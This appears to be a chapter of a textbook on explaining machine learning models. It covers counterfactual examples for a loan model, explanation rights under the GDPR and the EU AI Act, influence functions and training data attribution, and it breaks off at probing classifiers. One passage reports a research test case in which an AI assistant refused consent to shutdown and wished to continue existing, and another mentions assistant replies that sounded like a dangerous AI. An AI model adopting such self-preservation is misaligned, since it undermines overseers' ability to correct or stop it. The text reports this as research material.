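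For the loan model, y′ is 0. Suppose a change of 20 in income, or of 5 in debt, adds one unit to the distance d. With λ = 1, the best candidate has an income of 47.5 and an unchanged debt. Its score is −0.25, so the bank would still refuse. With λ = 10, the income is 49.75 and the score is −0.025. The income approaches 50 as λ grows but never reaches it. An example just short of the threshold isn't a counterfactual, so somebody has to round the income up and run the model on the result.

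Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies from person to person. Dividing by it lets a feature that varies a lot change more. Adding up absolute changes instead of their squares tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the example easier to explain. Without the scaling, the nearest approved applicant by squared changes has an income of 42 and a debt of 21, so both features change a little. By absolute changes, the nearest one has an income of 40 and a debt of 20.

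They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the law school entrance test and their race. For each student, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. One Black student had a predicted grade well below average:

| Distance | Grade average | Test score | Race |
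|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The unscaled distance produced a grade average outside the normal range because a change of two grade points is small compared with changes in test scores. The program also treated race as a number that could take any value, not as a category. It first assigned this student a race of −0.3, where 0 stood for white and 1 for Black, and the researchers had to restrict it to those two values.

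### Three true answers to one refusal

The loan model would have approved the applicant with any of these three forms:

| Change | Income | Debt | Score | Distance in raw units | Distance in typical spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 50 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Lower debt | 40 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Some of both | 45 | 22.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

Raw units are thousands, and the last column assumes typical spreads of 20 for income and 5 for debt. An analyst who measures in raw units will say the applicant needed less debt, while a colleague who scales by the spreads will say the applicant needed more income. Both examples are true, even though they come from the same model and the same form.

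Raw units are a poor choice because which change is nearest then depends on the units the bank uses in its records. If the bank recorded debt in hundreds, the debt change would be 50 units and the income change would be nearest. Scaling by spread removes this problem, but the result then depends on who the other customers are. At a branch where both income and debt typically vary by 10, the distances would be 1 for the income change and 0.5 for the debt change, so the debt change would be nearest again. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with two competing lenders. A year of employment is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, so the two might give the same person different explanations.

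Counterfactual examples therefore fail the first of the five conditions, that two analysts obtain the same artifact, unless the analysts agree on a distance measure beforehand. This disagreement is less serious than it is with heatmaps, because officers can enter both examples into the model and confirm that both reverse the refusal, without knowing anything about baselines. It becomes a problem when each officer has seen only one example and takes the feature it changes to be the reason for the refusal.

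Barocas and colleagues argue that the most sensible measure of distance is how much money, effort or time the change would take, and that this varies from person to person. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They showed 20 online workers a series of refused loan applications, each with two sets of changes that would have led to approval. The workers preferred the set that was nearer by a standard distance measure about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Two of them put the credit score at nearly opposite ends when ranking the features by how willing they were to change them. In a second study, with 41 people, a model that learned each person's limits and how burdensome they found different changes predicted their choices with 84% accuracy.

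### Sets and intervals

One response is to give people several examples. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting the search from different random points and keeping each distinct result. This works for models with many separate solutions, but for the loan model every search would end at the same form. To get more than one, the bank would have to hold one field fixed at a time, which gives the first two forms in the table.

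A reader who sees all three forms might notice that the debt is exactly half the income in each. The bank's rule is to approve anyone whose debt is no more than half their income, so an attentive reader can learn the whole loan model from three well-chosen examples. Three examples would reveal much less about a model with a hundred features.

Barocas and colleagues point out that firms like counterfactuals partly because a single example keeps the model secret. Many diverse examples, or a tool that lets people try out changes, would help the reader, but a lender that offers them risks revealing the whole model. The researchers doubt that firms would adopt such methods voluntarily.

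Another response is to replace the single point with a range for each feature. The bank could say that it would approve any income from 50 to 60 with any debt from 20 to 25, since even the worst combination, 50 and 25, scores 0. Ranges cover many inputs, so applicants can see that they needn't hit an exact figure. The bank still has to choose which ranges to give, because an income of 40 to 50 with a debt of 15 to 20 would also qualify.

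### Images and texts

For images, the nearest counterfactual is often useless to a person. One attack on image networks makes tiny changes to many pixels until the network gives the wrong answer, and Wachter and colleagues describe such an attack as a counterfactual by another name. The altered photograph of a dog looks the same as the original, but the network classifies it as something else. This counterfactual is true of the network, but a reader who compares the two pictures learns almost nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the new input has to be realistic as well as close, and that researchers need better descriptions of real images before they can rely on counterfactuals for them.

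Text poses a different difficulty because a program can't move a sentence a little in some direction, so researchers now often ask a language model to edit it. The language model writes fluently but may be wrong about which edits will change the output of the model being examined. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, measured how often such edits work. They used three language models to edit texts for BERT, a smaller model they had set up to classify the texts. One task was to sort news articles into four topics.

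In the simplest method, the language model gets one attempt at a minimal edit that changes the topic. In iFlip, the researchers' method, the classifier checks each attempt. If the topic hasn't changed, the language model tries again, up to a set number of times, with feedback that can include the classifier's confidence, attribution scores for the words and the language model's criticism of its last attempt. The table compares the simplest method with the version of iFlip that uses all three kinds of feedback. Another language model measures similarity, and a score of 1 means the edited article has the same meaning as the original.

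| Language model | One attempt: topic changed | One attempt: similarity | iFlip: topic changed | iFlip: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 31% | 0.58 | 75% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 0.86 | 98% | 0.47 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 42% | 0.71 | 98% | 0.46 |

With one attempt, most of the edits failed. Someone who read them without running the classifier would have formed false beliefs about it, and the edits might well have looked convincing because they were well written. With iFlip, nearly all the edits by the two larger language models worked, but the edited articles differed much more from the originals. If an edit turns a business story into a sports story, the classifier will unsurprisingly label it sports, and the reader learns little about the classifier's boundary between the two topics.

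The results depended on the task. For film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative, single attempts worked 59% to 92% of the time, and iFlip raised this to at least 97%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, iFlip with all three kinds of feedback still failed on 22% to 49% of the sentence pairs.

In these experiments, the language models wrote counterfactuals for a separate classifier, so the figures don't measure how well a language model can write them for its own answers. People can check those counterfactuals in the same way, though. If an assistant says that it would have recommended approval for a different application, anyone can give it that application in a new conversation and see whether it does. Without this check, the statement is only a plausible account of the assistant's behaviour.

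### What people learn from them

Experiments have given mixed results on whether counterfactuals suit people, as researchers have often assumed they do because people naturally think about what might have been. Choudhury and colleagues describe two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with over 330 participants in total. People who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than people who saw causal explanations or no explanation. They also found changes to categories alone easier to understand than changes to both categories and numbers.

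Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, cite five studies, one of them also by Warren and colleagues, in which counterfactuals improved people's measured performance. They also cite three that found no such improvement, and the same study by Warren and colleagues appears in both lists. In their own experiment, 236 people estimated the prices of houses in the Netherlands with the help of an AI. Each person belonged to one of four groups:

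- One group got no explanation.
- One got SHAP scores for the features of the house.
- One got a single counterfactual, describing a changed house for which the AI would have predicted a price 50,000 lower.
- One got an interval counterfactual, with a range for each feature instead of a single value.

In the first part, participants saw 20 houses, each with the AI's predicted price and an explanation, and estimated the true price. People with intervals did significantly better than people with no explanation. People with single counterfactuals (p = 0.08) or SHAP scores (p = 0.16) seemed to do slightly better too, but those differences could be due to chance.

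The second part directly tested the fourth of the five conditions, whether people had learned how the AI behaves. Participants saw 20 more houses and guessed the price the AI would predict for each. After each guess, they saw the AI's actual prediction and the explanation for it. No group did significantly better than another, so neither kind of counterfactual met the condition here.

In the last part, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or on their own judgement for each of 30 houses. When they could see all ten features, those given intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those given no explanation. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three features.

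Röber and colleagues found that intervals beat having no explanation and the other two types of explanation did not, but they found no significant differences between the three types. Their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations for understanding and trust is therefore too strong. The better price estimates may not reflect understanding either. People tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so the intervals may have improved estimates in the first part just by making people more willing to stay close to the AI's displayed price.

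The task may also have been too hard for anyone to learn much from 40 houses with ten features each. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that their task was more complex than those in other studies, and that online participants may have lacked motivation. With a simpler model, a few examples could be enough, as with the three loan forms.

Whether people prefer a counterfactual or a causal explanation seems to depend on what they are trying to do. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) compared the two for unexpected events in a smart home, such as a lamp that is on when someone expects it to be off. A causal explanation gives the reason the lamp came on, and a counterfactual describes what would have kept it off. The 17 participants preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix the problem, and causal explanations when they were short of time.

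Since studies with people are expensive, researchers usually judge counterfactuals with formulas that measure, for example, how many features changed or how far the counterfactual is from the original. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these formulas with the opinions of 167 people. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying they were. About 24 people rated each counterfactual.

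Across all the examples, six of the seven metrics had almost no correlation with the ratings (below 0.1 in size). One of the six was distance from the original, which the usual search minimises. The seventh metric had a correlation of 0.31. It measures how much closer the new input is to real cases of its new class than to cases of any other class. Some correlations were stronger within one dataset but reversed in another. Combining the metrics helped little, and including more than three or four generally made predictions of the ratings worse. With at most 30 examples per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, but a metric would need a strong correlation to stand in for people's opinions.

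Raters also agreed poorly with one another about the same counterfactual. They may have understood it the same way and disagreed only about whether it was satisfying, but their disagreement still makes it less likely that one well-made example will satisfy a whole group. Ratings are also weak evidence of learning, as Hase and Bansal found when they used counterfactual simulation to test other kinds of explanation.

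### The legal case for counterfactuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, but Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it gave nobody a legally binding right to have such a decision explained. They wanted organisations to provide counterfactuals anyway. An affected person could use one to understand the decision, contest it or decide what to change before applying again. The organisation would have fewer grounds to refuse, because it would not have to disclose its formula or other customers' data.

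The EU's highest court has since read the regulation more generously. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, which did not enable her to understand her score. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that the GDPR gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the system and its result. It also holds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

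The judgment also says that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual example provides at least part of that explanation. This is strong legal support for giving affected people such examples, but the judgment does not specify which of the many true examples a company should give, or whether one is enough.

Barocas and colleagues explain that American credit law instead requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. This is closer to an attribution with a baseline than to a counterfactual. Applicants can learn what counted against them, even if they can't change it, but they won't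 necessarily learn what would have been enough. For example, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

### The lender's choice

Because many counterfactuals are true, whoever picks one has some power over the person who receives it. Barocas and colleagues consider this a serious objection to the whole approach. Explanations are meant to give applicants back some control, but the lender decides which facts they see and has no obligation to choose in their interest. For example, an explanation of how to get a loan has to assume some interest rate. The lender could pick the rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan. In the worked example, if the applicant owed the debt of 25 to the same bank, the bank might prefer to recommend a higher income so that it could keep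 collecting interest on the debt.

The choice of counterfactual can also hide discrimination. Wachter and colleagues examined a network that predicted students' grades. For the Black students, the counterfactuals changed race, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The final counterfactuals for the white students changed only the test score, although the same network made the predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. A dishonest company could exploit this by searching only for examples that keep race fixed, which would all be true and give the same result to everyone who checked them.

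Even a well-meaning lender would find it hard to choose which change to suggest. It would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to judge which change is easiest for them. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices.

The objection is strongest when the lender privately selects a single example. A published rule for measuring distance would leave less room for self-interest, and applicants could say which fields they can change. Analysts inside the bank are better placed than applicants because they can run the model on any form they like instead of relying on an example someone else chose.

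### The EU AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect from such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the article also applies to decisions that aren't fully automated. It doesn't specify the form of the explanation, so a counterfactual might qualify. The bank's model would be covered because systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

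The EU AI Act originally applied this right from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But those sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the right exists only for such systems. Until December 2027, a refused applicant would probably do better to rely on the GDPR, if the bank's decision was fully automated.

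## What does a ranking of influential training examples show?

An analyst can rank the past loans in the training data by how much each one affected the refused applicant's score. Heatmaps and counterfactual examples describe only the finished model, so they can't show whether its weight on debt came from wrongly recorded old loans.

A past loan "affected" the applicant's score if taking it out of the training data and training the model again would change that score. The change is called the loan's leave-one-out effect. A bank with 100,000 past loans would have to train 100,000 more models to measure every effect, and for a large language model even one more training run may cost too much. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang,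 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

### Deriving the formula

A model's error on one training example z is its loss, L(z, θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. With n examples, training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Koh and Liang ask how those parameters would change if z counted slightly more or less than the other examples. They add a small weight ε to its loss, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ). Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n removes z altogether. The derivation has four steps:

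1. The gradient is zero at a minimum. At the new parameters, therefore, ∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters.
2. Let Δ be the change in the parameters. Since ∇R was zero at the old parameters, it is approximately HΔ at the new ones if Δ is small. H is a matrix called the Hessian.
3. Combining these gives HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. The loss on a test example changes by about ∇L(test) · Δ.

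Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the slope of the loss for one parameter changes as another parameter changes. The average loss can be pictured as a bowl with the trained parameters at the bottom. In a direction where the bowl is steep, a small movement would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, so removing one example moves the parameters very little, but it can move them a long way in a direction where the bowl is nearly flat.

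Read from right to left, the formula starts with the training example's gradient, which is the direction the parameters would start to move if that example were removed. The inverse Hessian turns this direction into an actual movement by accounting for how the other examples limit it. The test example's gradient then converts the movement into a change in the test example's loss.

A positive score means that removing the training example would make the model do worse on the test example, and a negative score means that removing it would make the model do better. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same signs for the model's confidence in its own prediction, which should fall when a training example with a positive score is removed.

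### A model fitted to four numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter, fit to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from the fit, so the best fit is the average, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so removing 10 should shift the fit by ¼ × −6 = −1.5. The gradient for a test value of 2 is 4 − 2 = 2, so the test loss should change by 2 × −1.5 = −3. The model is small enough that we can check these estimates by removing each number and refitting.

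| Number removed | Shift in the fit, predicted | Shift in the fit, true | Change in test loss, predicted | Change in test loss, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

The predicted shifts are too small because the formula uses the curvature from all four examples, and removing one number removes a quarter of that curvature. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining 0.75 gives the true shift of −2. With 1,000 examples, the error would be 0.1%.

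The second cause of error in the test loss is that the formula assumes the loss has a constant slope of 2, but the slope falls to zero as the fit approaches the test value. A change of −3 would take the loss from 2 to −1, which is impossible for a squared distance. This error also shrinks when each example moves the fit only slightly.

The formula puts the four numbers in the correct order from most helpful to most harmful. But it gives 10 the largest effect, whereas actually removing each number shows that 1 has the largest. The most helpful number for a test value of 2 is 1 rather than 2, because the fit is too high and 1 lowers it more than 2 does. So an influential example needn't resemble the case it influenced. A loan officer who searches the bank's list for comparable customers may not find any near the top.

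### Four children among 20,000 patients

Koh and Liang examined a network that correctly labelled a photograph as a fish, and some of the training images that most helped it do so were of dogs. Someone who expected the ranking to contain similar fish could easily take this for a mistake.

In another experiment, they used influence functions to find a fault that wasn't apparent from the model's weights. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those children had returned. The researchers deliberately removed 20 of the children who hadn't returned, which left four children, three of whom had. The model then misclassified many other children. The weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when the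 researchers computed influences for one misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

Influence functions succeeded here, although the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for. The model was also a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, whose loss really is shaped like a bowl. When the researchers removed individual examples and retrained a similar model that recognised handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the true changes.

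They also tested a small neural network on the digits. For its 100 most influential training examples, the estimated and true changes had a correlation of 0.86. That is impressive, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after each removal they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch.

### What the formula estimates for a deep network

The derivation assumes that the bowl has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually have many equally good sets of parameters, and engineers often stop training before it reaches any of them. The loss may then be flat or curve downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is undefined under these conditions. In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix whose curvature is never negative.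 They also add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the difference between these estimates and the true leave-one-out effects to five causes:

- Training from scratch can end at a different set of parameters, while the formula describes a small movement from the current ones.
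- Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- If training stopped early, much of the change from further training has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula approximates a curved response with a straight line.
- Computers only approximate the inverse matrix.

The first three causes accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that the estimates are accurate answers to another question, which is how the finished model would change if we made it do worse on one example while disturbing it as little as possible otherwise. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

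(1/n) × Σ D(new outputs, current outputs) − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ are the current parameters. The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data, measured by D, the Bregman divergence derived from the loss. The second term favours a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to θₛ.

The researchers tested this account by deleting random training examples and comparing the influence estimates with the changes in test loss under three procedures. The table gives the correlations for five networks that recognise handwritten digits.

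| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multilayer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures for retraining are probably noisy, because the researchers deleted only 20 random examples for each network and most examples hardly matter. Koh and Liang had tested the most influential examples, which may partly explain their better result. Still, the first column gives no evidence that these estimates predict the effect of retraining the network without an example.

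Bae and colleagues point out that many uses don't require the leave-one-out effect. An engineer searching for mislabelled examples only needs a ranking that puts suspicious ones near the top. But an auditor who asks whether the bank would have refused this applicant if it had never recorded a certain loan does need the leave-one-out effect, which the ranking doesn't show for a deep network.

### Influence in large language models

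A Hessian for a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Researchers use approximations that keep different amounts of information about curvature:

| Method | What replaces the Hessian |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing. Two texts count as related if they would push the parameters in similar directions. |
| TrackStar | A matrix that records how compressed gradients vary across the training texts and the test texts. The method gives less weight to directions that would otherwise dominate. |
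| K-FAC | A separate matrix for each layer, built from two much smaller ones. One describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. |

Ignoring curvature can cause serious errors in influence estimates. When Koh and Liang ignored it for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a 7, although many had done harm.

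*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a refined version of K-FAC called EK-FAC. Earlier work had studied models with at most 300 million parameters this way. The paper aimed to estimate the PBRF rather than the leave-one-out effect.

In one of Grosse and colleagues' test cases, an AI assistant refused consent to being shut down and said it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew. Another influential passage described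 a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift from shared words to shared themes in other test cases.

The estimates also depended heavily on word order. A training text that put each English sentence before its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on a request to translate English into Mandarin. Reversing the order reduced the influence to 0.030, although the content was the same. The researchers caution that influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, so a model might still learn to generalise across word orders over the full course of training.

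These results have other limits. The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the researchers did their calculations on models without this further training, and covered only some of each model's parameters. They could search only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they found.

### Do the top ten examples contain the right thing?

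The passage about Hal seems a sensible source for a reply about being shut down, but that only makes the ranking plausible. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, devised a stricter test, in which they knew which training sentences had taught the model something. It has three stages:

1. Choose a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
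2. Train one model on all the sentences and another without the separated ones. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Compute influences for those questions in the first model, and count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences come from the separated set.

The models were versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The table shows the best result from gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC for the largest training sets.

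| What the question tested | Example (correct / incorrect) | Share of the top ten that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
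| Facts, mixed public texts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 26% |

For facts, even 26% is probably far above chance, because the relevant sentences had to be found among more than five million. But typically only two or three of the top ten sentences for a fact mention both things the fact connects. Results may be worse in ordinary use for some patterns, because an analyst with a single output has no matching incorrect sentence to compare it with. Without that comparison, the rankings for reflexives and for words that need a negative were much less useful.

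An ordinary keyword search sometimes did as well or better. It found sentences with the right reflexive pronouns 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because the two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". It matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but did worse than the best one on the other patterns and on facts. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best for grammar, TrackStar was best for facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall.

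Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For words that need a negative, such as "anymore", some of the top sentences contained only a negative and others only a word of this kind. Sindlinger and colleagues also looked at K-FAC's top sentences for facts in the model trained on Wikipedia. Of these, 19% mentioned both things in the fact and 66% mentioned one. A model might learn to answer "France" partly because it has seen the word often, in which case sentences that mention only France would have contributed.

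About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments with no proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers suspect this happened because they scaled every gradient to the same length, which gave more weight to a name in a very short text.

### Removing or rewriting the influential examples

To test whether the indirectly relevant sentences are really influential or just look relevant to a linguist, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removed such sentences and retrained the model. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in small language models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training data.

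Removing these sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This was true for every pattern in all five models, and the median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences that best matched the test vocabulary reduced accuracy less. So influence rankings can identify sentences that help a model learn a pattern without containing it. But the experiment supports the ranking only for the 60,000 sentences as a group, so any particular sentence in the top ten could still be there by mistake.

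Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four language models with one to seven billion parameters and looked for the training examples that affect whether a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. One highly ranked example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with the response that a fictional character doesn't have one.

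Deleting the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. But when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the responses with refusals, the models declined to answer much more often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect. The ranking therefore identified examples worth editing, but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

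The models' starting points might explain the contrast between the two studies. Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the models had no earlier training to make up for the removed sentences. Luo and colleagues started with models that had probably already learned something about declining to answer, and deleting a few hundred or thousand later examples would not necessarily undo that.

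### Twelve methods of ranking

Analysts can rank training examples without influence functions. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families. Four methods use gradients, including one that follows Koh and Liang's formula. Three compare the model's internal activations, two use separate models that judge whether texts have similar meanings, and three count shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and applied every method to 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

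Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and methods based on meaning was negligible. This was true across models of different sizes and makes. Even among gradient methods, rankings computed with the Hessian had almost no correlation, on average, with those computed without it.

The researchers also checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and only pairs of methods from the same family consistently exceeded 75%. The check can reverse a method's order if that improves the prediction, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that two lists have the same documents at the top.

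As with feature attributions, the methods disagree partly because they measure different things. For example, a document that shares many words with an output may have taught the model nothing. Two analysts using different methods could produce lists of ten documents that barely overlap, and a reader couldn't tell from either list which kind of method produced it. Schoenegger and Roth warn that a dishonest party could try several methods and present the one that supports the claim it wants to make.

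### Influence on a concept

An influence ranking usually starts from one particular output, so it can reflect incidental details of that output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advises someone to take violent revenge and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech. The researchers wanted to know what had made the model malicious, but when they grouped the influential training data by topic, standard influence functions brought up legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

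Their remedy is to replace the loss on the test output with the strength of a concept inside the model. They take a direction v in the model's activations that tends to accompany the concept, such as "evil". If a(test) is the activation for the test input, the estimate becomes

influence on the concept = ∇(v · a(test)) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

For the advice about revenge, the leading topics were now slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

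Kowal and colleagues tested the new method on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful examples included bad medical advice and insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top and retrained the model, and then another language model scored the results for malice. Removing the examples ranked highest by either standard influence functions or the new method made the model less malicious, and the new method did better on all four datasets.

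A shortcut ignores gradients and measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept. It was about 20 times faster than the gradient-based method but sometimes failed completely on examples of faulty mathematics, which don't look malicious. On a real collection of conversations, where the harmful examples were more obvious, the shortcut performed best. A model trained on the 5% of the data that the shortcut ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its malice score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

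This approach lets a group agree in advance on what they want to explain. They also have to agree that the chosen direction really represents "evil", which is a further claim about the model that someone has to test.

### What can a reader conclude from ten documents?

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, and an analyst gives two officers the ten past loans with the most influence on a refusal. The officers have good reason to check those ten records first. Koh and Liang simulated this kind of search after mislabeling 10% of the emails in a spam filter's training data. Checking the emails in order of each one's estimated effect on its own loss repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

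The ranking doesn't show that the refusal rests on those ten loans. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in their language models was spread over many passages, and even the highest-ranked ones did not account for most of it. To find out what would happen without the top-ranked loan, the bank has to retrain the network without it, preferably more than once because the result also varies with the random seed.

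Drawing conclusions from what is missing from a ranking is also risky. When Grosse and colleagues looked at replies in which an assistant talked like a dangerous AI, the most influential examples they found were science fiction and articles about the risks of AI, with nothing about complex plans. They took this as weak evidence that the model was imitating such texts rather than planning. But they acknowledge that if a model had learned to plan from many examples, each might have contributed too little to appear near the top.

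There seems to be little research on how people read these rankings. Grosse and colleagues asked crowdworkers to read the top few passages for seven test cases, summarise them and explain how they related to the model's output. The workers found most of the passages relevant. This shows that people can make sense of the rankings, but the study didn't measure whether they all saw the same connection or could predict the model's behaviour better afterwards. People asked to relate two texts can usually find some connection, so a stronger test would mix in passages chosen at random.

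Kowal and colleagues warn that people who look through a few top examples for a common theme may miss patterns, disagree with one another or find what they already believed. An officer who suspects bad record-keeping and a colleague who suspects prejudice against young borrowers might each find support in the same ten loans.

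## What does a probing classifier show?

If an officer suspects that the bank's network treats young borrowers unfairly, an analyst can check whether the network's activations contain the applicant's age. The usual way is to train a probe:

1. Choose a property, such as being under 30.
2. Label a set of applications as having the property or not.
3. Run the applications through the network and record the activations at one layer.
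4. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on applications held back from the fitting.
6. Repeat for the other layers.

Most probes are linear, which means that they compute

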